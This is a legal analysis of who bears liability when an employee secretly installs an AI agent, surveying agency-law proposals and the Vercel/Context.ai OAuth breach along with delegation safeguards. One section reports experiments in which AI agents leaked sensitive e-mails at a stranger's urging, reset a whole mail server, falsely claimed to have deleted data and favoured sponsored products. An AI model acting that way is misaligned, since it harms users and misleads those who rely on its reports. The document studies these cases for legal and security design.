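Legal scholars were debating programs that make contracts for people decades before an employee could easily install one. Most had in mind a user who chose the software and could have chosen differently. In the purchasing example, the company did not choose the software and may first learn of the AI agent from a supplier's invoice. Each proposal should therefore be tested against a case in which the supposed principal never knew the AI agent existed.

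*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents today. The Restatement takes the same position, but Kolt adds that it qualifies this with the words "at present" and cites one article in support but none of the earlier scholars who disagreed. Scholars still disagree about whether the law should start to treat AI agents as legal agents, and whether agency law is useful even if it doesn't.

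### Software as a legal agent

*A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, makes the fullest case for applying agency law to software. According to Kolt, they suggested that AI agents could be "constructive agents", meaning that a court would treat the software as a legal agent even though it never agreed to act for anyone. On one reading of their work, the case for applying agency law grows stronger as the software becomes more autonomous.

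Agency law is attractive here because it already deals with helpers who use their own judgment. Matthew Scherer, whom Kolt quotes, notes that a human legal agent may depart from the principal's expectations and sometimes act directly against instructions. Agency law has rules for both. Under this theory, a person who uses an AI agent would be liable for whatever it does within its authority.

If a court applied the theory to the $86,000 order, it would still have to decide who the principal was. A court might not require the software's consent, but if it didn't require the company's either, the company would become the principal of any program that any employee ran. If the company's consent is still required, the AI agent had no actual authority. It also wasn't a properly appointed subagent, because the ban ruled out delegating the order to it. Kolt mentions an exception for emergencies in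 which the principal cannot be reached and its interests need protection, but an order for parts will rarely be an emergency.

The supplier could not rely on the apparent authority of software it had never heard of. It would have to rely on the clerk's apparent authority, which it could have done without the theory. So Chopra and White's approach would probably protect an employer that knew nothing about the software. This is an inference, since they wrote 14 years before OpenClaw came out.

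They also saw no benefit in continuing to deny legal personality to AI agents that hold significant executive power. Desai and Riedl (2026) quote them in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, but object that companies would use the software's separate status to limit their own liability, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article that raises a different objection to legal personality for AI agents. Corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question and replace, but an AI agent may have nobody in that role. A statute might address this by requiring every such AI agent to carry insurance, but that would not help the supplier here, because a clerk who is hiding an AI agent from the company is unlikely to have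 insured it.

### Bellia, Bayern and Chesterman

Anthony Bellia rejected the idea of software as a legal agent in *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001). In a sentence that Kolt quotes, he wrote that giving bots actual authority would create a relationship "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent." He also thought that bots only followed their programmers' instructions and exercised no judgment. Kolt replies that this no longer describes the technology, because AI agents can now withhold information and deceive people. That answers the point about judgment, but the software still hasn't agreed to serve anyone, and the supplier still can't sue it.

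Shawn Bayern, in *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), argues that agency law "needlessly complicates" the law's response when an algorithm does something unexpected. He adds that the rules on a legal agent's own liability have no role if the software isn't a legal person. In the purchasing example, when an order doesn't bind the company, the supplier can sue the clerk for breach of the implied warranty of authority. If the AI agent were the legal agent, that claim would be against a program with no money.

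Simon Chesterman objects in *We, the Robots?* (2021) that agency law "ceases to be useful at precisely the point" where AI causes the most difficulty. A principal is not bound when a legal agent acts beyond its actual or apparent authority, and the hardest cases are those in which software acts beyond its user's control. An AI agent's $86,000 order on behalf of a clerk with a $10,000 limit is one such case.

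Matthew Oliver, another sceptic whom Kolt quotes, worries that if people are liable only for AI agents they control, they can escape liability by controlling them less. An employer could do this by never checking its laptops for AI agents.

If these writers are right, the AI agent is most naturally seen as the user's tool, and the loss falls first on the clerk. The company bears the loss only if the clerk had authority to place the order or, for the false safety rating, was acting within the scope of employment. Bellia, Bayern and Chesterman are not quoted on unapproved software, so this too is an inference.

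The main objection to the sceptics' view is that an AI agent, unlike a faulty spreadsheet, can choose a supplier and negotiate a price. Kolt insists that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors." A sceptic can accept this and still hold the user responsible, since a person can be liable for a dangerous instrument even though the instrument isn't a person. Of all the theories, the sceptics' view is the easiest to apply when the employer didn't know about the software, because it doesn't require the employer to have appointed the software as its agent.

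### Kolt's use of agency law as a lens

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for finding problems, and does not examine whether a court should apply it directly to AI agents. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which website to use, what to sell or how to market it. The AI agent must use discretion, may know things the user doesn't, may serve someone else's interests and may create other AI agents to help. Principals have long had the same problems with human legal agents.

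The usual remedies work less well on software. A sales commission gives it no reason to work harder, a fine doesn't deter it, and a human supervisor may be unable to follow what it does at full speed. Kolt therefore proposes three principles for governing AI agents:

- **Inclusivity:** AI agents should serve a wider range of interests than those of their direct users.
- **Visibility:** regulators and developers should make AI agents easier to identify and monitor, for instance through identifiers and activity logs.
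- **Liability:** the law should divide responsibility among the people and companies that design, operate and use AI agents.

Kolt would decide who pays by looking at each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. In the purchasing example, the clerk was best placed to stop the order but probably can't pay $86,000. The developer knows most about the software. The company has money and controls its mail system, so it would probably bear at least part of the loss, even though it didn't know about the AI agent. This conclusion about the company is an inference, because Kolt discusses parties that design, operate or use the software, and a company that banned it may be none of these.

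Two of Kolt's other suggestions could weaken a defense of ignorance. Kolt would adapt the Restatement's rule on negligent selection and supervision to companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Kolt also doubts whether liability should be limited to foreseeable harm when the software's behavior is hard to predict. Without that limit, the company could not avoid liability by showing that nobody expected the clerk's software to answer safety questions.

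Desai and Riedl, responding to an earlier draft, criticize both inclusivity and visibility. They argue that a developer who must serve many competing interests needs to know which comes first, and that Kolt gives no ranking. They also find it inconsistent to recommend monitoring tools while doubting that people can monitor AI agents. The published article has a fair answer to the second criticism, which is that a log can record what an AI agent did even if nobody understands the model inside it. The log helps an employer only if the employer can get it, and it may be in the employee's private account.

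Kolt also points out that the standard of care might discourage large developers from making specialized products. Agency law expects more of a specialist, so an AI agent built for purchasing should meet a higher standard than a general-purpose one. The rule would also produce an odd result for employee-installed agents. If a clerk used an unsuitable general-purpose program, that program would have to meet only the lower standard.

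### Loyalty, disclosure and stolen authority

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025), by computer scientist Mark Riedl and law professor Deven Desai, starts from a problem their fields share, that instructions always leave something out. Its example is a principal who wants a document delivered overnight for at most $100. A human agent who chooses a $95 courier over a $75 one has probably acted within implied authority. One who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. Developers train AI agents to fill such gaps sensibly, but an AI agent that overspends can't repay anything.

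Riedl and Desai would add agency law's duties of loyalty and disclosure to that training. A loyal AI agent would not buy an item for $450 when the same item was available for $425, even if its provider had a deal with the more expensive seller. Under the duty of disclosure, an AI agent would tell outsiders that it was software and whom it represented.

Loyalty becomes harder to define when the user is an employee. The clerk is the AI agent's user, but the company pays for the parts. If the clerk wants to buy them from a friend's firm at an inflated price, an AI agent loyal to its user would place the order. Placing that order by hand would breach the clerk's duty of loyalty to the company. So training an AI agent to be loyal to its user could make cheating an employer easier.

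Disclosure would be more useful to the company because a supplier that knew it was dealing with an AI agent would have more reason to check an unusually large order. As in *CSX*, a statement from the software that it represents the company would not by itself establish apparent authority.

Riedl and Desai say that apparent authority puts the risk on the principal, who is responsible for managing how much authority its legal agents seem to have. In their view, a third party may rely on a job title, a business card or an e-mail signature. Under *CSX*, however, such things help the third party only if the company was responsible for them.

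They also expect existing payment systems to limit the damage, because a bank can often reverse a card payment and will refuse a purchase above the card's limit. That protects a consumer whose AI agent buys the wrong book, but it does much less for a company whose supplier ships $86,000 of parts and sends an invoice, because there is no card payment to reverse.

In their 2026 article, Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents, because an agency relationship requires consent, which software can't give, and its penalties work only on someone who fears them. They instead treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look to engineering for solutions. They also want the law to hold the companies behind AI agents responsible for their products.

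Much of their confidence rests on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program requests a service from another. An AI agent can't buy anything unless the seller's system accepts its request, and that system will usually require a verified account and a means of payment. They think this answers the fear Jonathan Zittrain raised that an AI agent could order a thousand pizzas by mistake.

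The weakness of this argument is that a verified account doesn't prove authority. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw can operate a computer much as a person does and get around some barriers, but they reply that it would still have to pass authentication. That is a good answer when a stranger's AI agent tries to get in, but the agent the clerk installed has the clerk's real password, so it passes the supplier's check while exceeding the clerk's limit.

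Holding "the companies behind AI agents" responsible is also harder when there may be no such company. OpenClaw is an open-source project, and a clerk can write a simple AI agent at home. The supplier could still pursue the language model's provider, but that provider may have done nothing wrong and may never have heard of the clerk's employer.

Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. The entrepreneur honored the prices and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. An employer can do neither until it discovers the software, which may not happen until the first invoice arrives, so their approach offers little help before then.

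### Developers as hidden principals

In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025) argues that the companies that design, build and market AI agents have a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what the software does, even while it supposedly acts for the user. She calls these companies shadow principals. In her view, agency law has no adequate way to deal with them, but she would adapt its existing tools rather than replace them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the same term for developers, platform providers and advertisers whose aims an AI agent may also serve.

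If a developer is in some sense a principal, it should presumably bear some of the loss. This would matter most when the developer's influence caused the harm, such as when an update switches on automatic sending and a customer is misled although no employee was careless. Lee's account would give a court a reason to consider the developer's responsibility in such cases.

A developer would object that it sells the same product to millions of people and knows nothing about this clerk's spending limit. Lee could reply that under agency law, a principal can already be liable on a contract even if it was undisclosed to the third party. But an undisclosed principal has usually appointed the legal agent to do its business, while the developer wants subscription fees and has no interest in owning $86,000 of parts.

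Lee's theory adds the developer as a possible principal but doesn't establish whether the employer is one too. At most, the employer could use the developer's influence to argue that it should not bear the whole loss.

### When AI agents can't perform a legal agent's duties

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in detail that the analogy with human agents fails. One problem is that an AI agent has no clear principal. The model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product around it and the user all shape what the AI agent does, whereas agency law is designed for relationships between one principal and one legal agent.

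Another problem is that AI agents can't reliably perform the duties that a legal agent owes. Cheong and colleagues collect examples from other researchers' experiments. One AI agent disclosed 124 e-mails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than its owner described a request as urgent. Another reset an entire mail server to delete a single e-mail. A third told a researcher that it had deleted some names, but they remained in its working context. In a separate study of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

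Desai and Riedl cite work by the same lead researcher, Shapira, but draw a milder conclusion. They stress that malicious users initiated all the harmful acts, often with substantial effort and sometimes without success. This offers an employer only limited reassurance, because a clerk's mailbox receives messages from strangers every day, and nobody at the company is watching how an AI agent it doesn't know about answers them.

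The usual methods of enforcing a legal agent's duties don't work on software, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. Cheong and colleagues think "liability should sit with whoever is best positioned to manage the risk", and would spread responsibility across the supply chain. Legislators could assign duties to each participant in advance, as the EU's AI Act does. After an accident, courts could apply strict liability to certain kinds of harm, or require a defendant that holds the evidence to disprove fault.

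They reject *respondeat superior*, the American name for an employer's vicarious liability, as a way to make providers pay. Courts decide whether an employee acted within the scope of employment by considering factors such as personal motives, which an AI agent does not have. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission that makes many of the same arguments, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It suggests that because the software has no private life, it would be more natural to treat everything it does as within the scope of employment and hold the provider fully responsible.

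*Agents Aren't Agents* also explains why an AI agent can't be its provider's subagent. A subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of those of the legal agent who appointed it. An AI agent has no assets, and its developer's instructions can override its user's. The paper concludes that the provider is the only plausible legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) likewise considers treating the provider as the customer's legal agent, and notes that a customer might ratify something the provider had no authority to do.

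When a clerk installs the agent, the clerk is the provider's customer. The company has no contract with the provider and never appointed it, so under these theories the provider would not be the company's legal agent unless the company later ratified the provider's actions. The clerk might have a claim against the provider, but the provider's terms of service may severely limit it.

The objections to treating software as an employee also matter less when a human employee is involved. Desai and Riedl point out that software can't consent, and Cheong and colleagues add that liability can't deter it and that it has no personal motives. The clerk consented to work for the company, can be deterred by the risk of losing the job, and has personal motives. A customer misled by the false safety rating can therefore base a vicarious liability claim on the clerk's carelessness, without addressing the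 software's legal status.

The supply chain they describe runs from the model's trainer to its user and doesn't separately include an employer who isn't the user. The principle that liability should follow the ability to manage risk could still apply to the company, because it controls the clerk's laptop and access to the customer database. On that inference, the company would share the loss if it could have blocked the software at reasonable cost.

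### Liability without a guilty mind

Some legal rules depend on what a person intended, and software may have no intentions. According to Kolt, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) to solve this by judging AI agents by objective standards or by ascribing intentions to them. They also hold that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care, so the people who use the software would remain responsible for it.

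That principle would help the customer when vicarious liability normally fails because the clerk was careful and an unexpected update caused the false safety rating. A court that compared the message with what a careful human assistant would have sent could find a breach of duty despite the clerk's precautions. The company might then have to pay, whether or not it knew about the software. This is only an inference, since it goes further than anything Kolt quotes from Ayres and Balkin.

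To apply an objective standard, a court needs something to compare conduct with. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no profession whose normal practice could set the standard, and that benchmarks rank models without showing what conduct is acceptable. Ayres and Balkin's principle suggests using the human standard. A court has a rough idea of how a careful purchasing clerk answers a safety question. The clerk looks up the rating or passes the question to an engineer.

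The supplier would gain less, because contract law already judges most statements by how a reasonable person would understand them. The supplier's problem is that the clerk lacked authority, and judging the AI agent's intentions objectively wouldn't change that.

Mihailis Diamantis's articles on liability for algorithms include *Employed Algorithms: A Labor Model of Corporate Liability for AI* (2023). If a company had to answer for its algorithms as it does for its employees, it would usually be liable for harm they caused in the course of its business. This rule is easy to apply to an agent the company approved. When an employee installs an agent without approval, it is unclear who hired it, because an employee such as a purchasing clerk normally has no authority to hire staff.

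In *Ilkiw*, an employer was liable for its driver's carelessness in letting another man drive. By analogy, a company could be liable for the clerk's carelessness in bringing in the AI agent, even if the agent never became one of its "employees". But that is an ordinary claim based on the clerk's conduct, and the labor model would add to it only if courts held the company liable for the software's errors when the clerk had been careful. The company would have a strong objection to answering for a worker it had forbidden anyone to hire.

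### A public register

In November 2026, Blycha, Myint and colleagues proposed an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" in *Law at the Speed of AI*. Organizations would register each AI agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person. Machine-readable legal documents would set the limits of the agent's authority, and software would check the agent's actions against those limits as they happened.

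The proposal addresses what it calls the legal attribution gap. Existing technical systems can show that an AI agent had permission to enter an account, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. The clerk's AI agent illustrates this gap because it had a working password but no authority to spend $86,000.

Blycha and colleagues are unusual in discussing unapproved AI agents directly. In a footnote, they say they understand that most organizations now use such software, often without their directors' knowledge. Directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves about the company and to maintain systems that report serious risks. The authors conclude that harm from unapproved AI agents falls within what a director "ought to know", even if the director knows nothing about them. They rely on Australian, British and American authorities.

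They cite no survey for the claim that most organizations are affected, and the claim fits poorly with the interviews at 27 Australian infrastructure operators, none of which reported an unapproved AI agent. But the legal argument doesn't depend on the software being widespread, because a director can foresee a risk before it has reached most companies.

If a director should have known about the AI agent, the misled customer would have a stronger argument that the company was negligent, because the company could hardly call the danger unforeseeable. Blycha and colleagues add that an AI agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk, which would also address Kolt's concern about limiting liability to foreseeable harm. The supplier would benefit much less, because a director who merely should have known about the AI agent has neither made the clerk appear authorized nor ratified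 the order.

The register would make it easier to identify who should pay for harm that an approved AI agent causes. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether that person should be strictly liable. They warn that strict liability without a practical way to manage and insure the risk would discourage people from using AI agents.

A clerk who ignores the company's ban may also ignore the register. To address this, the paper proposes that organizations admit only registered AI agents, so that a supplier's system would turn the clerk's away. This would work if the AI agent had to connect to that system as an AI agent. But if it sends an ordinary e-mail from the clerk's mailbox, the supplier will see no difference between its message and one from the clerk. The paper lists participants outside the framework and remaining liability under the common law among the scheme's limits.

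### The proposals compared

In the table, "inferred" marks a result that applies a proposal to the purchasing example and that its authors do not state.

| Proposal | What the AI agent is | Who bears the loss | Result for an employee-installed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and White | A constructive legal agent, and possibly a legal person later | The principal, for authorized acts | Inferred: the company is usually protected, unless the clerk had apparent authority |
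| Bellia, Bayern and Chesterman | Not a legal agent | Inferred: the user first | Inferred: the clerk pays, and the company pays only if it is responsible for the clerk's act |
| Kolt | An actor that raises the same problems as a human legal agent | Designers, operators and users, according to their ability to prevent and repair harm | Inferred: the company probably bears a share |
| Riedl and Desai | Software that should be loyal to its user and disclose whom it represents | The principal, where there is apparent authority | Inferred: the company pays if its own conduct made the clerk appear authorized |
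| Desai and Riedl | Software, with agency law as a guide to its risks | The companies behind AI agents | Inferred: the provider answers for its product, but there may be no provider to sue |
| Lee | Software acting for a user under a developer's hidden influence | Inferred: the developer bears a share | Inferred: the developer may share the loss, while the employer's position stays open |
| Cheong and colleagues | A system that many companies shape and that can't perform a legal agent's duties | Participants in the supply chain, according to their ability to manage the risk | Inferred: the company shares the loss if it could reasonably have blocked the software |
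| *Agents Aren't Agents* | Software whose provider may be a legal agent | The provider | Inferred: the provider is not the company's legal agent unless the company ratifies its acts |
| Ayres and Balkin | A risky agent without intentions | The people who use it, judged by objective standards | Inferred: the company may pay for the false rating even if the clerk was careful |
| Diamantis | Inferred: a kind of employee | The company that employs the algorithm | Inferred: the company can deny having hired it, but may still be liable for the clerk's carelessness |
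| Blycha and colleagues | A registered legal object tied to a legal person | Inferred: the person named in the register | Stated: the harm is within what directors ought to know. Inferred: this helps the customer more than the supplier |

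## The Vercel breach: designing delegation that an organization can see and limit

In April 2026 Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps for other businesses, announced that an attacker had entered its internal systems. The attacker got in through an AI product that a Vercel employee had connected to a work account. The case is about security rather than authority to make contracts, because no supplier or customer dealt with the product. But the employee gave the product access much as the clerk in the purchasing example might, and an employer can limit that access in several ways.

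### From one grant to Vercel's customers

Context.ai released the product, AI Office Suite, in June 2025. According to the company's *Security Update* (2026), users worked with AI agents on presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could let the agents act in outside applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account on Google Workspace, Google's package of business e-mail, calendars and file storage, and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to the company's Workspace.

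The attacker broke into Context.ai first. According to Forrester's *Game Over For Trust*, a Context.ai employee had downloaded a cheat for the online game Roblox bundled with password-stealing malware. Context.ai detected an intrusion into its cloud servers in March 2026, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one affected customer and shut the product down. It didn't learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also copied tokens, the digital keys that connected the suite to its users' other accounts. One of those tokens apparently gave the attacker access to Vercel's Workspace.

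Vercel (2026) reported in a security bulletin that the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's account on Vercel's platform, and from there reached an internal environment. The attacker then decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings where developers often keep passwords and access keys. Variables that customers had marked as "sensitive" had stronger protection. Vercel at first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a small number of additional accounts in a wider search of its logs. It closed the incident on 16 October.

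Neither company's statement mentions a policy that the employee broke. Vercel may have had no rule about such products, or may have allowed them. Neither statement suggests that an AI agent malfunctioned.

No lawsuit over the breach appears to have been reported as of early December 2026. A Vercel customer who sued could argue that Vercel had failed to take reasonable care of the credentials it stored, without having to prove that the employee had authority to sign up for the suite. The customer would probably begin with Context.ai's remark about Vercel's settings, though Context.ai, which had lost the tokens, had an obvious interest in making that remark. Vercel could reply that it judged the attacker to be highly sophisticated and that customers could have marked their credentials as sensitive.

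### What an OAuth grant delegates

The employee's grant used OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give one service access to an account at another without sharing the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. The user approves a set of permissions, called scopes, such as reading or sending mail. Google then issues tokens to the app, which stores them on its own servers (Agarwal, 2026, *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*). An access token typically expires quickly, but a refresh token lets the app get new ones without asking the user again.

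South and colleagues describe continued access while the user is offline as a key requirement of OAuth, and an AI agent that sorts mail overnight depends on it. But anyone who steals a working token may get the same access without the password or the extra login step that normally protects the account. IT Brief UK reports that app connections like these often persist long after the employee sets them up and that security teams rarely see them. Closing an app's servers, as Context.ai did, doesn't by itself cancel a token that someone has already copied, so somebody still has to revoke it.

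A scope controls access to an account, which is different from legal authority. A scope that lets an app send mail can't stop it from emailing an order for more than $10,000. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that current systems typically use fixed scopes, while AI agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the task and the risk.

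A provider in Context.ai's position might argue that the employer agreed to the connection because its settings allowed it. The employer controls those settings, so a court could treat them as a manifestation of its wishes. But a default that no administrator changed would be weak evidence of what the employer wanted. The provider would also need to have reasonably believed that an ordinary employee had authority to open the company's data to it. In *National Auto Lenders*, clicks by ordinary staff did not bind their employer, although that employer had warned the other side.

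### Administrator approval and reasonable security

A company can require an administrator to approve an outside app before any employee connects it. Whether it does so helps determine if its security measures were reasonable, which is the question in a negligence claim and under Article 32 of the GDPR. The Victorian regulator had already held that policy and guidance alone were not enough for child protection work. After the Vercel breach, a company that lets each employee decide will also find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

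The company also could not easily claim that it had no way of knowing about the grant. Vercel published the app's identifier and urged other Workspace administrators to check for it immediately, so an administrator who looks can find such a grant.

A company's usual checks on its suppliers may miss a product like the AI Office Suite. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* argues that the attackers exploited a "definition gap" rather than a gap in procurement. Context.ai was not selling anything to Vercel and seems instead to have been buying from it, since The Stack quotes Vercel's chief executive calling Context.ai a "customer". Reviewing apps when they request access, rather than when the company buys them, would cover free products that employees try out.

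Approval works only if the administrator reads the requests. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who see too many permission requests start granting them without proper review. An administrator with 50 requests waiting could easily do the same. It would help to approve narrow permissions for common tools in advance and save careful review for apps that request permission to send mail or read whole databases.

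Requiring approval for OAuth grants also doesn't stop an AI agent that doesn't need a grant. By default, OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it, according to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026). If the clerk is already signed in to the company's mail, OpenClaw may be able to use the same browser session. So the company would also need to control what staff can run on its laptops and what each account can reach. If the clerk's account can't export 3,000 customer records, an AI agent using that account can't either. South and colleagues recommend starting with limits like these because ordinary software can enforce them even when someone has tricked the AI agent.

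### A separate identity and apparent authority

IMDA recommends that every AI agent have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising AI agent. One central system should issue and track these identities. An AI agent that orders parts would then write from an account labeled as software, and the company could tell the agent's messages from the clerk's in its records.

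This matters for apparent authority because a supplier who knows that software sent an order needs some reason to believe the company lets software place such orders. The company can tell suppliers what the labeled account may buy, but doing so also strengthens a supplier's case that any order within those limits binds the company. The e-mail address in *CSX* proved little because Recovery Express had done nothing else to present its user as a buyer. A company that creates a purchasing account for an AI agent and announces it to suppliers has done much more to present the agent as authorized to buy.

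None of this changes what the supplier sees when an unapproved AI agent writes from the clerk's mailbox, but the company might notice the agent. Once approved AI agents have their own accounts, an employee's account that sends 40 orders at three in the morning looks suspicious.

### Spending limits that a supplier can check

The clerk's $10,000 limit does little to protect the company against a regular supplier who has never heard of it. A supplier who could look up the limit, and knew they should, would struggle to claim they reasonably believed the clerk could spend $86,000.

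In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a system for such checks that their own company, ChainIT, designed. They start from the problem CSX had, which is that a business usually can't verify that whoever sent a particular order has current authority from the organization. In their design, the organization keeps an up-to-date record of who may do what. A registered AI agent can receive narrower authority, with limits on each transaction and on the total, and a person must approve anything beyond those limits. Each approval covers one exact transaction, so changing the amount or the payee invalidates it.

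The system also sets money aside from the budget before an order goes through, so two orders sent at the same moment can't both spend the same remaining $10,000. If the company had limited the clerk's total spending, this would stop an AI agent from splitting an $86,000 purchase into nine smaller orders.

A company can get much of the legal benefit by sending its suppliers a letter stating the limit, as the notices in *National Auto Lenders* show. The protection depends on the supplier knowing about the limit, so an online register that suppliers have never heard of would probably protect the company no better than a rule in the employee handbook. If checking the register became routine in a trade, however, a supplier who didn't check would have more trouble showing that its belief that the agent had authority was reasonable.

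Publishing the limit has a drawback for the company. A supplier who looks it up before accepting an $8,000 order has excellent evidence that the clerk was authorized to place that order, even if forbidden software wrote it.

### Logs, breach reports and ratification

Vercel found the additional compromised accounts by searching its records of network requests and of who had read which environment variables. The Victorian child protection department could not tell what its employee had typed into ChatGPT. If a company had good database logs, it could list the 3,000 customers whose records the AI agent opened and would not have to rely on the clerk's memory. It could give a data-protection authority a sound first estimate within the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, and correct it later if a wider search found more.

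Logs can also be decisive evidence of whether the company ratified the $86,000 order, because they may show whether a manager had seen the invoice when the company kept the parts. The company has to decide what to record before it knows whether the record will help it or the supplier.

IMDA advises organizations to make sure nobody can delete the records of an AI agent's failures. An employee-installed agent is unlikely to meet that standard. By default, OpenClaw writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears on restart, so a clerk who reboots a laptop may destroy the best evidence without meaning to. The company can keep its own logs on the mail server, the database and the purchasing system. Those logs will show what the clerk's account did, but often not whether the clerk or the software did it.

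### Expiry, departures and lingering authority

An expiring grant limits how long a forgotten connection stays dangerous. The Vercel employee could have connected the suite as early as June 2025, about nine months before Context.ai detected the intrusion. If Vercel had required employees to renew such grants every 30 days, the attacker might have stolen a token that no longer worked, but this is uncertain because neither company has said when the employee signed up or last used the product. IMDA recommends that permissions for AI agents last only for a set time or a single session.

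When an employee leaves, the company should close their account, revoke its tokens and cancel any access keys the employee created for software. It also has to consider access through accounts it doesn't control. In the Ontario hospital breach, the AI agent found the meeting through an old invitation in a former physician's personal calendar, and closing the physician's hospital account would not have removed that invitation.

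These steps stop the software, but they don't end apparent authority, because a regular supplier may still reasonably believe the clerk works for the company. If the AI agent keeps ordering from the former clerk's home computer and a personal e-mail address, revoking the company's tokens won't help, but a short message telling suppliers that the clerk has left probably would.

### An approved alternative to a ban

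In March 2026, Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-owned enterprises to avoid installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to People Matters. Two months later, IMDA published advice on using OpenClaw more safely. It suggested running the software on a separate device with its own accounts, giving each AI agent a narrow job, and requiring human approval for payments and for messages sent on the organization's behalf. IMDA preferred building the approval step into the system over relying on a written instruction, which an AI agent may "forget".

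Staff may still use forbidden tools if the approved one is much harder to use. IMDA reports that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding tools in phases. At first, developers had to set up complicated software to isolate the tools, and the tools kept asking them for approval. For the second phase, GovTech simplified the setup and let AI agents run some commands inside a contained environment without asking each time.

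The company in the purchasing example could divide the clerk's work by risk. Dayos, a business software company described in IMDA's framework, did this with requests to its IT department. Its AI agent handles the 60% that are low-risk and easy to reverse, such as password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A purchasing agent could check stock and draft orders by itself, while a person approved each order before it went out. Safety questions from customers would go to an engineer.

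*Lockhart* suggests that offering an approved tool would probably not defeat a vicarious liability claim if the clerk used a forbidden one anyway. It would help more against a claim that the company itself was careless, because the company could show that it had given staff a practical way to follow the rule. But the company would also be more clearly responsible for the approved tool. It would plainly be the tool's user, so under California's AB 316 it couldn't blame the AI agent's autonomy for harm.

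### Proposals for verifiable delegation

South and colleagues want the outsider who deals with an AI agent to be able to verify whom it acts for and what it may do. They would extend OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, as follows:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or an employer's own login system.
2. The user registers the AI agent with that provider, and the agent receives a token that describes it.
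3. The user signs a delegation token that names the user and the AI agent and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it.
4. A website or other service checks these tokens before it lets the AI agent act.

South and colleagues compare this with the security procedures that parties can agree on under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and expect it to reduce the need for apparent authority. Users could write permissions in plain language, which a language model would translate into formal rules for them to review. But they acknowledge that a reviewer may miss a mistake in the translation, and that an attacker could manipulate the model into granting more than the user intended. Identity providers such as Google could also track where each AI agent goes.

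The delegation token shows that the clerk authorized the AI agent, but the supplier also needs proof that the company authorized the clerk to spend $86,000. To provide it, the company would have to run the identity system itself and stop employees from delegating more authority than they have, which IMDA also recommends. Blackburn and colleagues' design fits the supplier's problem better because it centers on the organization's own record of authority.

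Signed payment mandates apply a similar idea to purchases. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, writes that existing payment systems offer limited support for delegating authority to software or for evidence of what a user intended. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide both, and gave it to the Alliance in April 2026. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing the payment standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

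Under the AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the final purchase and signs it. A user who will be absent signs a set of constraints in advance, such as a maximum price, which also name the digital key of the AI agent that may use them. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs the specific purchase and sends it to the merchant with the signed constraints. The merchant must check the purchase against every constraint before completing the sale, using ordinary software rather than a language model. The payment side checks a second mandate in the same way.

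If the clerk had signed a mandate for up to $10,000, an $86,000 purchase would fail the merchant's check. The signed documents would also help settle whether the clerk or the software had exceeded the instructions. But if the clerk had carelessly signed a mandate for $100,000, the purchase would pass, and AP2 would prove only what the clerk wanted, not what the company allowed. As of July 2026, Lumar's *AP2* described the protocol's adoption as "early pilots".

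Singapore's framework is broader and less technical. It tells organizations how to assess, limit and monitor their AI agents but doesn't give suppliers a way to verify an order. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

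### What suppliers would have to refuse

All of these proposals depend on somebody enrolling the AI agent, and a clerk who has installed one secretly has good reason not to enroll it. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", the spread of AI agents without central management, but its remedy, a central catalog, won't include an AI agent that nobody registered.

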